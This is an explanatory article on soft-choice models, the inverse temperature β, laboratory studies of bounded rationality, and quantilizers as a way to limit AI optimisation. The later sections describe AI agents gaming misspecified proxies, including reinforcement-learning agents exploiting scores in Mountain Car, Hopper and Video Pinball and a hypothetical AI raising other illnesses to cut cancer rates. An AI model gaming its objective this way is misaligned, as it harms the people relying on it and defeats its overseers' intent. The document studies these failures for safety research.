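This is a bell curve of the same width, centred on β instead of 0. The agent's average utility is therefore β, and Z = exp(β²/2). The logarithm of the density ratio is βU − log Z, and averaging it over the agent's choices gives

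KL = β² − β²/2 = β²/2.

The agent therefore effectively considers about N·exp(−β²/2) of its N options. For a million options, this number is about 135,000 at β = 2 and 335 at β = 4, and it falls to 1 at β = √(2 ln N) ≈ 5.3.

The bell curve cannot keep moving to the right, because there is a best option, with a utility of about 4.9 in a typical set of a million. *Linearization effect in multifractal analysis* (Angeletti, Mézard and colleagues, 2010) describes a physical system that explores many configurations at high temperature, like a liquid, and freezes into the few with the lowest energy below a critical temperature. In the units used here, the critical point is β = √(2 ln N). The lecture notes *Information Theory and Statistical Physics* (2010) show that log Z grows with the square of β up to this point and linearly beyond it. The slope of log Z is the agent's average utility, so past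 the critical point a higher β hardly improves the choice.

These results are for infinitely large systems. Angeletti and colleagues note that even there, only the entropy per magnet vanishes. The total entropy stays above zero, so several configurations remain occupied. With only a million options, the change is also more gradual than the formula suggests. The table below gives both counts for a million utilities placed at evenly spaced quantiles of the normal distribution, which is close to a typical sample.

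| β | Expected draws | N·exp(−β²/2) | Actual effective number, exp(H) | Inverse Simpson count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 607,000 | 607,000 | 368,000 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 135,000 | 136,000 | 21,000 |
| 3 | 27,000 | 11,100 | 12,300 | 630 |
| 4 | 120,000 | 335 | 760 | 48 |
| 5 | 281,000 | 3.7 | 78 | 10 |
| 5.26 | 325,000 | 1 | 50 | 8 |
| 8 | 691,000 | below 1 | 4 | 2 |

At β = 2 the agent inspects 2,400 options while 136,000 stay in play, and at β = 4 it inspects 120,000 while 760 stay in play. Up to β = 3 the formula is within about 10% of the actual effective number. At β = 4 it is too low by more than half, and at the critical point it gives one option where the entropy gives 50. The inverse Simpson count there is only 8, because the best option alone has a 32% chance of being chosen and the rest of the probability is spread thinly over many others. (With a million equally likely options,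 the chance of choosing the best one is the expected number of draws divided by a million.)

Whether the agent considers "a handful" of alternatives near β = 5.3 therefore depends on how we count them. *Participation ratio for constraint-driven condensation with superextensive mass* (2017) uses the participation ratio to identify the transition. Beyond the critical β, a few terms dominate Z, and the chance that two choices coincide no longer shrinks to zero as the system grows. The lower rows also depend on the particular sample, since another million draws would have different top scores. In the frozen phase the participation ratio varies widely between samples, and *Theory and Experiments for Disordered Elastic Manifolds, Depinning, Avalanches, and Sandpiles* (2021) notes that these fluctuations do not average out.

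### Equal steps in β are not equal steps in selectivity

For someone who controls an agent through β, a move from 3 to 4 has a much larger proportional effect than a move from 0 to 1. With normal utilities, the first unit of β divides the effective number of alternatives by 1.6. By the formula, the second unit divides it by 4.5, the third by 12 and the fourth by 33.

The general rule follows from KL = β·E[U] − log Z, where E[U] is the agent's average utility. The derivative of log Z with respect to β is E[U], and the derivative of E[U] is the variance of the utility over the agent's own choices. Two terms cancel, which leaves

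dKL/dβ = β · Var(U).

A small increase in β therefore has a large effect when β is already high and the agent's choices still vary widely in utility. With normal utilities, the variance of the chosen utilities stays at 1 until the agent runs out of better options, so the KL divergence grows as β²/2. In the simulation with utilities x², the agent's choices cluster near the maximum utility, and the variance shrinks roughly as 1/β². The effective share is then about e/(2β), so doubling β only halves it.

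The effective share is much more sensitive to β when utilities have heavier tails. *Exponential Random Energy Model* finds that the change of regime occurs at β = 1 when the scores have an exponential tail, regardless of the number of options. For utilities that follow the exponential distribution with mean 1, the effective share in a very large set is 74% at β = 0.5, 9% at β = 0.8 and 0.1% at β = 0.9. For normal utilities with the same standard deviation, it is still 67% at β = 0.9. Interpreting β therefore requires knowing the shape of the utility distribution as well as its scale, which the first section discusses.

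It is safer to choose the effective share first and then calculate β from it. With normal utilities, a share of 10% requires β ≈ 2.15, a share of 1% requires 3.03, and a share of 0.1% requires 3.72. Each tenfold reduction in the share requires a smaller increase in β than the one before.

In practice a designer would have to estimate the effective share from a sample of actions, which is unreliable when β is high. Suppose the designer draws 1,000 actions from γ, reweights them by exp(βU) and calculates the share. The result cannot be lower than one in 1,000, because even the most selective agent must choose one of the sampled actions. The true share could be one in a million if the actions that receive most of the weight are too rare to appear in the sample. Angeletti and colleagues study the same difficulty in signal analysis, where averages of high powers depend on rare large values. They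 find that above a critical power, averages over the data fail to estimate the true average, however long the record is.

### Bits of selection

AI researchers have a separate tradition of measuring how strongly a process selects. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a measure based on the rank of the outcome achieved. It uses the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as that one, calculated by counting or with some prior measure. The optimisation power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over this share. The second best of eight outcomes is worth 2 bits, since a random pick would do at least as well one time in four. An outcome that only one random try in a million would match or beat is worth 19.9 bits.

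Yudkowsky's measure applies to a single outcome, while the effective share describes the agent's whole distribution. To compare them, one can average the bits over everything the agent might do, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) does, with the base distribution as the probability measure. With normal utilities and β = 2, the effective share is 13.6%, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 2.9 bits. On Yudkowsky's measure, the average is 6.1 bits. The expected number of draws is 2,400, or 11.2 bits.

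The 6.1 bits include some luck. A random pick from a large set averages 1.4 bits, although its KL divergence is zero, because the measure counts good outcomes however they come about and is never negative. For any rule that favours better actions, the KL divergence is at most the average bits of selection. This bound holds because an action at the edge of the top fraction s of the base distribution cannot have a density ratio above 1/s. All the better actions have ratios at least as high, so their probabilities would otherwise add up to more than one.

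Yudkowsky's measure uses only a ranking of the outcomes, so changing the units of utility doesn't affect it, but it also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that a solution can take ten thousand more bits to find and be only slightly better than what humans already have. A commenter there gives an example in which half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first bit of optimisation then secures at least 0.99, and another hundred bits add at most 0.01. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure that accounts for utilities without depending on their scale, but doesn't find a satisfactory one. One candidate it examines turns utilities into probabilities with a softmax, and doubling the utilities then doubles the number of bits. The effective share avoids this problem because it depends only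 on the agent's choice probabilities and the base distribution, but like Yudkowsky's measure, it doesn't capture how much utility the agent gained.

Other critics complained that the measure leaves out the work involved. Another commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compares a program that does subtraction with one that solves arbitrary logic puzzles. If a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either task, the two programs get the same number of bits, although the second would be far more powerful. A reader of Yudkowsky's post separates power, which an observer can judge from results, from effort, which depends on the search method. Bits of selection measure power in this sense. The number of draws measures effort for one particular method, and an agent that could calculate the best option directly would get the same result without drawing.

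All these counts depend on the base distribution. Yudkowsky observes that people measure from their own level of ability, so they give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even ones a chimpanzee could hardly find. Getting a play as good as Shakespeare's by randomly reordering the letters in a book would take far more than a trillion tries. If the base distribution were plays by competent playwrights, the same play might represent only ten or twenty bits of optimisation.

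## Does the inverse temperature describe how people choose?

If β measures the resources a person can use to make a decision, a β estimated from someone's choices should rise when that person gets more time or practice. It should also apply to other tasks with similar demands. Economists have looked for these patterns mainly in games, and psychologists mainly in timed tasks with a single decision-maker.

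### Two players who both choose softly

In a game, the payoff of an action depends on what the other players do. If everyone chooses softly, their choice probabilities must be worked out together. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defines a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player makes a soft choice based on expected payoffs that are correct given how the others actually choose. If everyone uses the Boltzmann rule, this is a logit equilibrium. As β grows, it approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by choosing differently.

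A common test case is a lopsided version of matching pennies that Jack Ochs used in a 1995 experiment. The row player picks Up or Down, and the column player picks Left or Right. The row player earns 9 at (Up, Left), 1 at (Down, Right) and nothing otherwise. The column player earns 1 at (Up, Right) and (Down, Left) and nothing otherwise.

In the Nash equilibrium, the row player goes Up half the time. If the row player went Up more often, the column player would always go Right, and the row player would then do better with Down. The column player goes Left one time in ten, which makes Up and Down equally profitable, since 9 × 0.1 = 1 × 0.9. Raising the row player's prize from 1 to 9 therefore changes only the column player's behaviour.

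A logit equilibrium is different. Let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. Up then earns 9q on average and Down earns 1 − q, while Left earns 1 − p and Right earns p. The equilibrium solves two equations at once:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(10q − 1))) and q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(1 − 2p))).

| β | P(Up) | P(Left) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 42% |
| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 2 | 86% | 19% |
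| 5 | 70% | 12% |
| 10 | 61% | 10% |
| ∞ (Nash) | 50% | 10% |

At every β between the two extremes, the row player chooses Up more than half the time. This is because a soft column player still chooses Left more than one time in ten, and the more often they choose Left, the more attractive Up becomes.

### What laboratory players do

Real players also choose Up more than half the time. McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber had six groups of twelve people play this game, with payoffs in units of ten cents. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) lists the session results, which average 64% Up and 23% Left. The logit equilibrium correctly predicts the direction of the departure from Nash.

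The predicted size is wrong, however. In a logit equilibrium, the row player goes Up 64% of the time only if β is about 0.15, where the column player goes Left 49% of the time, or about 7.5, where Left drops to 11%. No single β produces both observed numbers. Goeree and colleagues found the same problem in Ochs's data, where the fitted logit model overestimates how strongly row players respond to their own large prize.

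Their explanation is that people are averse to risk, so a prize of 9 is worth less than nine times as much to them as a prize of 1. They set the utility of x units of money to x^(1−r), where r = 0 means indifference to risk, and estimated r = 0.43 from these experiments. A prize of 9 then has a utility of only 3.5. With this utility function, the logit equilibrium at β = 4 is about 64% Up and 25% Left, close to what the players did.

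To test the explanation, Goeree and colleagues designed a game in which each player chooses between a safe action that pays 200 or 160 cents and a risky one that pays 370 or 10. They prove that if players care only about expected money, the column player takes the risky action at least half the time in a logit equilibrium, whatever the value of β. When 68 people played the game in six sessions, the column players took the risky action 35% of the time overall and less than half the time in every session. The same people also chose between pairs of lotteries, which gave a separate estimate of risk aversion, r = 0.31. The logit equilibrium computed with the error and risk-aversion values from the lottery choices comes close to the average behaviour in the game.

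McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber also multiplied the row player's payoffs by four in one version of matching pennies. Under the Boltzmann rule, this should have the same effect as quadrupling that player's β. The share of Up went from 63% to 59%, and the share of Left stayed at about 25%. Goeree and colleagues show that the predicted change is almost zero with their estimate of risk aversion. But a player with a fixed limit on information would not respond to higher stakes either, so this result alone does not favour risk aversion over a fixed limit.

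### Does β rise with practice?

Ochs also ran the game with a prize of 4 instead of 9, for which the Nash equilibrium is 50% Up and 20% Left. *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) reproduces McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates of β for successive blocks of 16 rounds, which are 1.85, 1.57 and 3.31 with payoffs in 1982 US cents. For the last four rounds the estimate is effectively infinite, so the players seem to have learned to play the Nash equilibrium.

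The row players chose Up 53%, 57% and 61% of the time in the three full blocks, moving away from the Nash value of 50% even as the estimated β roughly doubled. The estimate rose because the column players moved closer to their Nash frequency. In the last four rounds, the row players chose Up only 45.5% of the time. No logit equilibrium of this game has Up below 50%, so the closest fit was Nash play.

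Turocy tried a second method, which takes the opponents' observed frequencies as given and finds the β that best fits the players' responses. For the last four rounds this gives β = 0, equivalent to flipping a coin, whereas the first method gives infinity. He then simulated players with a true β of 1.5. In 100 simulated data sets of 50 rounds each, the first method's estimates ranged from 0 to 5.2, and about half fell between 1.05 and 1.88. β seems to rise with experience, but estimates from a short run of play are too noisy to show this reliably.

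### Puzzles against the clock

An experimenter can vary a resource directly by setting a time limit. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, had thirty people solve visual puzzles online. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles arranged in a ring. Subjects had to choose the colours of three central circles so that every patch contained at least one circle that matched a central circle in colour and position. Only one of the eight possible answers worked. After 90 practice trials of ten seconds each, the subjects did 285 test trials that lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. They did not know in advance how long a trial would last, so they could not adapt their strategy to it.

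Ortega and Stocker fitted the Boltzmann rule with a base distribution taken from each subject's overall choice frequencies. They assumed that the time limit affects only β and that the puzzle affects only the utilities of the eight answers. Five puzzles and three time limits give 105 independent choice probabilities per subject, which the model must fit with only 35 relative utilities and three values of β, whose common scale is arbitrary. If time pressure had changed which wrong answers people found tempting, the model would have fitted badly.

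The model fitted well, with an average discrepancy of 0.035 bits from the observed choices. β rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time allowed, so each doubling of the time added about the same amount. Without the base distribution, the discrepancy was 0.050 bits, because subjects in a hurry fell back on their most frequent answers. Ortega and Stocker take this as evidence against every soft rule that starts from a uniform base, including the usual logit equilibrium. They measured the discrepancy on the same choices they had used to estimate the model, so the result does not show how well the model would predict new ones.

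One of the five puzzles had not appeared during practice. It was the most common puzzle with black and white swapped, but the subjects failed to learn its solution, and their fitted utilities for its answers were nearly flat. They presumably wanted to solve it as much as the other puzzles. "Utility" in this model therefore includes what a person has learned about a puzzle, and some of the limits on subjects' thinking are reflected in U rather than in β.

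### Reaching for a target

Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, studied much faster decisions. Ten people moved a robotic handle towards one of four overlapping targets. The movement always lasted 300 milliseconds, but the time allowed for starting it varied. The average reaction time was 202 milliseconds under the looser limit and 154 under the stricter one. Under the stricter limit, people hit the target less often, and the endpoint of a movement carried less information about the target, 1.42 bits instead of 1.56.

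Schach and colleagues also calculated the best hit rate that each person could have reached with the same amount of information, given how unsteadily that person's hand moved. On average, the subjects achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over using no information. In *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task*, all participants also performed close to the optimal trade-off between information and utility. These results fit the theory, but they do not distinguish the Boltzmann rule from slightly different soft rules, which lose very little utility for the same amount of information and so would also appear highly efficient.

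A stronger test is whether β stays the same when the task changes. In some blocks, Schach and colleagues made one target much more likely than the others. The subjects then needed only about 1.0 to 1.1 bits and hit the target about as often as before. Estimates of β did not differ significantly between the two kinds of block (p = 0.477), although they tended to be higher when all targets were equally likely. With ten subjects, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

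### A preference for simple habits

Limited memory, like time pressure, may make people fall back on familiar actions. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) studies people who must learn what to do in several situations. A rule with a separate action for each situation takes more memory than one that mostly repeats the same action. The paper's theory, policy compression, is that people give up some reward to use a simpler rule.

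The theory leads to the Boltzmann rule, with the person's own average behaviour across situations as the base distribution, as in Matějka and McKay's model of costly attention. Lai and Gershman found the predicted bias across a set of tasks. People too often chose the actions they used frequently in general, and ignored part of what they knew about the situation. The bias was stronger when the best actions overlapped between situations and when people had more to remember. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (2025) extends the theory to choices among many actions and connects the limit on information to the Hick–Hyman law, the finding that people respond more slowly when they have more options.

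In policy compression, a person's stable characteristic is their capacity, the maximum amount of information their choices can carry about the situation. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, a study of mice, notes that capacity and task structure together determine β. In the earlier example with utilities 0, 1 and 2, an agent at β = 1 has a KL divergence of 0.27. If the middle action is removed and the agent's limit stays at 0.27, its β falls to 0.86. So a change in β between tasks is not evidence that a person's capacity has changed.

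### Why β is hard to pin down

If someone picks tea over coffee 73% of the time, the product of β and their utility difference is 1. They could be choosing carefully with a slight preference for tea, or carelessly with a strong one, and more data on tea and coffee will not show which. Experimenters avoid the problem by paying participants and treating money as utility, but the matching-pennies results show that when that assumption is wrong, a player who dislikes risk looks like an erratic player who is indifferent to risk.

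Curiosity can have the same effect. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown odds, and a researcher uses each machine's average payout so far as its utility. If many rounds remain, the best plan may be to try the machine that looks worse, since it might turn out to be better. The researcher would record these choices as errors and estimate a low β. The researcher could check for this by testing whether such choices become rarer towards the end, when few rounds remain in which to use what the person learns.

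Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, raise a more general problem. In the random-utility account, the Boltzmann rule requires independent Gumbel errors. Haile and colleagues prove that if the errors need only be independent with mean zero, a quantal response equilibrium can match any behaviour in any single game, as long as players take every action at least occasionally. The same is true if the errors are identically distributed but may be correlated.

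Their construction is simple with two actions. Suppose action B is worth one unit more than action A, but people choose A 90% of the time. Let the error in judging A be +1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1, and let B have no error. The average error is zero, yet A looks better 90% of the time. A good fit to one game is therefore no evidence for the general theory, however many times people play the game.

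The logit version does rule out some behaviour, because it has only one free parameter. The 64% and 23% in matching pennies contradict it if utility equals money. But how much it rules out depends on the game. Haile and colleagues discuss a game with three actions per player, one of which players almost never take over a wide range of β. Adjusting β can then produce nearly any split between the other two, as long as players take the better one at least as often as the other.

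In response to an earlier draft, *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) restricts the choice probabilities directly. Every action must have a positive probability, and the probabilities must change smoothly with the payoffs. An action must become more likely when its own expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, and better actions must be more likely than worse ones. Choices in any single game can violate the last condition, which makes the theory testable. The conditions also allow many soft rules besides the Boltzmann rule.

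Haile and colleagues recommend comparing behaviour across games while holding the distribution of errors fixed, but they report that researchers usually estimate a new β for each treatment. A single error distribution accounted for behaviour across versions of the traveller's dilemma, but did poorly when Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin Kuan Chong applied it to a range of different games. McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates, as Turocy cites them, also vary. They are about 1.3 for one four-action game and 0.25 for a five-action game, although both games have payoffs in 1982 cents.

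The 2002 estimates of risk aversion, r, vary far less than those of β. Across three sets of matching-pennies experiments, r was 0.42, 0.44 and 0.43, while β was 100, 7 and 24. Goeree and colleagues suspect that differences in payoff scales, subjects and procedures explain the spread in β. Comparing one person's β under different time limits in the same task avoids most of these differences, so the timed experiments are better evidence that β measures resources than any value carried over from one game to another.

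## What is a quantilizer, and what does it guarantee?

A quantilizer chooses softly by design, even if it could easily find the top-scoring action, whereas the people in these experiments did so because they ran short of time or memory. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, which MIRI announced in November 2015, ahead of a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference.

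Taylor starts with a utility function that omits something its operators care about. They can't add what is missing because they don't know what they have overlooked. But people's ordinary behaviour reflects many concerns that nobody thinks to write into a goal. In MIRI's example, an AI system that is supposed to cure cancer could reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness, and a badly specified goal might give this plan a high score. Medical researchers hardly ever do such things, so the plan has a tiny probability in a distribution of the actions they would probably take. A quantilizer uses the utility function to find good actions and the human distribution to keep bizarre ones rare.

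### Drawing from the top fraction

To find the top fraction q of the base distribution γ, a quantilizer starts from the action with the highest expected proxy utility U and works down to a cutoff, where the actions it has passed make up a fraction q of γ. The probabilities are then:

- an action above the cutoff has probability γ(a)/q
- an action below the cutoff has probability 0
- the action at the cutoff gets whatever probability is left.

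With three equally likely actions of utilities 0, 1 and 2, and q = 0.5, the best action gets probability (1/3)/0.5 = 2/3, the middle one gets the remaining 1/3, and the worst gets none. At q = 0.1 the best action gets all the probability, because its base probability is already more than a tenth. The rule therefore only makes sense for large sets of actions, in which no single action has much base probability. Setting q = 1 gives pure imitation of the base distribution, and q approaching 0 gives maximisation.

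If q is not too small, an agent can approximate the rule by sampling. For q = 0.1, it can draw 1,000 actions from γ, score them all, and pick one of the best 100 at random. Sampling is impractical when q is one in a billion, and the agent would have to search for good actions instead. The LessWrong topic page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design that could be built.

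Suppose a school has 1,000 applicants for a teaching post and knows only their former pupils' test scores. One applicant has the highest score because he leaked the answers. The school is certain to hire him if it picks the top scorer, but has only a 1% chance of hiring him if it draws at random from the top 100. The comments on *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 blog post by Ryan Carey, discuss a similar case and caution that if teachers know test scores count, they may all exploit the test as far as they can, and then the pool no longer contains a fixed, small amount of cheating.

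### Why not accept any plan that is good enough?

MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for an action that reaches some minimum level of expected utility. A plain satisficer accepts any action that meets this threshold, even a harmful one. A trading system that needs a 5% return could reach it with a careful portfolio or by manipulating the market, and the satisficing rule gives it no reason to prefer the portfolio.

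A satisficer might also meet its threshold by building a maximiser with the same utility function and handing it the task. For a system that is good at programming, this could be easier than working out its own plan, and the maximiser would not stop at the threshold. MIRI argues that maximising can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If people build such a maximiser one time in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most one time in 100 million, however high the plan scores. This protection would be much weaker if the people whose behaviour γ describes often handed their tasks to powerful optimisers.

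One could fix the satisficer by having it sample from γ, restricted to the actions that clear the threshold. If those actions make up a tenth of γ, the modified satisficer is a quantilizer with q = 0.1. But if they make up only a millionth of γ, the agent may take them a million times as often as people would. A quantilizer avoids this by fixing the share of γ in advance and letting that share determine the threshold.

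### The bound on cost

Suppose the cost c(a) = U(a) − V(a) is never negative. Under the definition above, no action has a probability greater than γ(a)/q. If Q is the quantilizer's distribution, its expected cost is therefore

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ [γ(a)/q]·c(a) = (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a).

The sum on the right is the expected cost of drawing from the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times this expected cost, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are costly or why. If the expected cost under γ is at most k, the expected true utility is at least the expected proxy utility minus k/q.

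*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random apple is very likely to be fine, even if we can't vouch for any particular one, whereas a hard search for an extreme apple might select only bad ones. The safety comes from choosing at random, and moderation alone doesn't provide it. Suppose a million actions are equally likely under the base distribution, and an agent always takes the one at the 90th percentile. The action is mediocre, but the agent takes it a million times as often as it would by sampling from the base distribution. If that action is harmful, the agent still picks it every time. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) similarly uses random choice among states with high observed reward to protect an agent whose reward signal is sometimes wrong.

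The 1/q limit applies to very good actions as well as very bad ones. If people would find a cure one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 finds it at most one time in 100,000. MIRI accepts that such agents give up some of the benefits of advanced AI along with the risks. Taylor outlines "targeted-impact" quantilization, which requires low impact only within a chosen domain, so the agent can have a large effect elsewhere.

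### No rule with the same bound scores higher

Taylor also proves that quantilization is optimal among rules that guarantee an expected cost of at most k/q when the designer knows only that the cost is non-negative and averages k under γ.

Suppose a rule chooses some action a* with a probability p(a*) greater than γ(a*)/q. The cost could be c(a*) = k/γ(a*) for that action and zero for all others. The average cost under γ is then k, as assumed, but the rule's expected cost is p(a*)·k/γ(a*), which exceeds k/q. A rule that meets the designer's requirement must therefore keep every density ratio at or below 1/q. The rule that gets the most proxy utility within that limit is a quantilizer, which gives the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

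The same argument rules out some popular ways of combining imitation with optimisation. Carey points out that an algorithm that maximises a weighted sum of the proxy reward and a bonus for human-like behaviour may still choose one fixed action. If the actions form a continuum, each action has a base probability of zero, so the hidden cost of the chosen one can be as large as we like without affecting the average cost under γ. An action that people never take is dangerous for the same reason.

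The theorem assumes that the designer does not know which actions are costly. Suppose an agent skips the top 1% of the ranking, where the proxy is most suspect, and draws from the next 10%. Its density ratios still reach 10, so its worst-case cost is the same as if it drew from the top 10%. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution, its average proxy utility falls from 1.75 to 1.61. Skipping the top helps only if the designer has some reason to think that costs concentrate there.

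### An action that people take one time in a million

Suppose the proxy scores follow a standard normal distribution under γ. One action has a base probability of one in a million and scores slightly higher than all the others, but it does 100,000 units of damage that the proxy doesn't measure. No other action does any hidden damage, so the expected hidden damage under γ is 0.1 units.

| q | Probability of the harmful action | Average proxy utility | Expected cost | Expected true utility |
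|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 200,000 | 1.40 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | 10 | −7.3 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.37 | 100 | −97 |

At q = 0.1 the agent takes the harmful action one time in 100,000, and its expected true utility is 0.75, compared with −0.1 for imitation. A maximiser takes the harmful action every time and loses about 100,000. At q = 0.01 the agent does worse than imitation, because lowering q from 0.1 raises the expected harm from 1 to 10 but adds only 0.92 to the proxy utility.

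The best value here is q ≈ 0.18. In general, the guaranteed true utility is highest when q times the gap between the average score of the top fraction and the score at its cutoff equals k. If the damage is ten times smaller, the best q is about 0.026. If it is ten times larger, the best q is about 0.82, which is close to imitation. The designer therefore needs a fairly good estimate of how much hidden damage ordinary behaviour does. *When to use quantilization* adds that imitation is best if all actions have about the same proxy score, since departing from γ then has risks and no benefit. When the set of actions is very large and k is above zero, maximisation is almost never best, because the average score of the top fraction would have to grow faster than 1/q as q shrinks.

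The theorem takes q, the expected error and a trusted distribution as given, but *Embedded Agency* treats how to choose q, how to estimate the error and where to get such a distribution as open problems.

### When the proxy can also underrate an action

So far we have assumed that the cost is never negative, so the proxy may overrate actions but never underrates them. Carey (2019) drops this assumption and divides the true utility into an explicit reward, which is the proxy, and an implicit reward for everything the proxy omits. The only thing known about the implicit reward is that human demonstrations lose at most k of it on average. The reasoning is that a teacher may forget to state a requirement, but must then follow it in the demonstrations.

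The quantilizer's guarantee survives if hidden benefits have an upper limit b. One can add b to every cost, which makes all of them non-negative, apply the bound, and subtract b again. The expected cost is then at most

k/q + b·(1 − q)/q.

With k = 0.1 and q = 0.1, this limit is 1 if there are no hidden benefits and 10 if an action can be up to one unit better than its score. The increase is so large because hidden benefits in common actions can offset hidden harm in rare ones, so the demonstrations may look nearly harmless on average even if a few actions are terrible. Carey proves that a quantilizer still has the best guarantee in this case.

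If instead hidden losses have a limit b and hidden benefits have none, either maximisation or imitation has the best guarantee. With the same three equally likely actions, k = 0.1 and b = 1, the maximiser gets at least 2 − 1 = 1, and the imitator gets at least its average score of 1 minus 0.1, or 0.9. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 never takes the lowest-scoring action. That action might have the hidden benefit while the other two carry the full loss, so the quantilizer is guaranteed only its average score of 1.67 minus 1, or 0.67. Raising b to 2 lowers the maximiser's guarantee to 0, which leaves imitation with the best guarantee.

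If losses and benefits are both unbounded, only imitating γ carries any guarantee. Any rule that differs from γ must take some action more often than γ does and another less often. Suppose the action it takes more often has a huge hidden cost, the action it takes less often has a huge hidden benefit, and the two cancel out under γ. The demonstrations look harmless, but the rule's losses can be arbitrarily large, even if it is a quantilizer with q = 0.99.

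In *When to use quantilization*, Carey argues that the consequences of a fully autonomous AI system's actions could be astronomically good or bad, so no limit applies in either direction and only imitation is safe in theory. Taylor's assumption may hold for narrower tasks, under several conditions. Doing somewhat better than a human must be enough, and the humans must have expressed everything important in either the utility function or their demonstrations. The agent must also not make enormous unseen benefits rarer than they are under human behaviour. In 2019, Carey considered it an open question whether any important task meets these conditions.

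### Three games with the wrong score

Carey tested quantilization in three simulated environments where the agent received a proxy reward that differed from the true one. Each human demonstration was a whole run of the game, so "the top fraction" means the runs with the highest proxy reward. Carey trained neural networks to imitate those runs and compared them with networks that imitated all runs and with reinforcement-learning agents that maximised the proxy.

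- **Mountain Car** (901 human runs) has a car in a valley that should reach the finish as fast as possible. The proxy rewards it at each step for being further to the right. The maximiser learned to stay on the right-hand hill without finishing.
- **Hopper** (3,835 runs) has a simulated robot that should keep moving forward without falling. The proxy is its average forward lean, which goes with better performance in human runs. The maximiser leaned forward and fell over.
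- **Video Pinball** (380 runs) uses the game's own score as the proxy. The true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely. The maximiser used the trick.

The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the maximisers in all three environments. Against plain imitation they did less well. The abstract states that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but the results show a clear advantage over imitation only in Hopper at q = 0.01. Larger values of q brought no substantial improvement there, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. (The description of the methods gives a range of q from 0.125 to 0.5, while the results also cover 0.1 and 0.01.)

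Imitation also beat the maximisers in Mountain Car and Video Pinball, so those two games mainly show the value of staying close to human play. They provide no evidence that ranking the human runs by the proxy helped. Only Hopper provides that evidence, presumably because people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better.

Quantilization worked best in Hopper, where it has no guarantee. Of the three environments, only Video Pinball meets the condition for the guarantee, because its hidden part is a penalty and can never be positive. Carey notes that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, while these networks only approximate one from a limited sample of runs. Small samples may matter a great deal at low q, since the top 1% is about 38 runs in Hopper but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball.

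### A maximiser with a few bits of output

A 2021 post by the LessWrong user itaibn0, listed in *Quantilization*, argues that a quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect maximiser that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. That is 3.3 bits when q = 0.1 and about 20 bits when q is one in a million.

To see why, suppose that the base distribution consists of random strings of bits and that a maximiser may output any plan of n bits. A random string starts with the maximiser's favourite plan about one time in 2ⁿ. The top fraction 2⁻ⁿ of strings is therefore about as good as that plan or better, so a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does roughly as well as the maximiser. Conversely, a maximiser with n bits of output can specify a plan from the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ. In a long numbered list of plans that a fixed formula has generated pseudo-randomly, about one plan in 2ⁿ belongs to that fraction, so the first such plan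 has a number of around 2ⁿ, which takes about n bits to write down. Both arguments hold only up to a constant number of extra bits. The post concludes that quantilizers are a failure, because MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and found the idea unsatisfactory.

This criticism is correct for a base distribution of random strings. If a useful plan takes 1,000 bits to describe, the quantilizer needs a q of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Its expected cost is then guaranteed only to be at most about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times that of the base distribution, which is too loose a limit to offer any protection. A commenter makes the same point with the example of a humanoid robot that is supposed to make coffee, where nearly all random motor commands leave it twitching on the floor.

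Taylor, however, had human-like actions in mind. The commenter imagines people who steer the robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 based on their behaviour does better than they do. The commenter grants that this quantilizer is technically equivalent to a program that imitates humans and takes its random seed from a superintelligence with two bits of output. But the imitator supplies almost the entire plan, and the two bits only select one of four human-like attempts.

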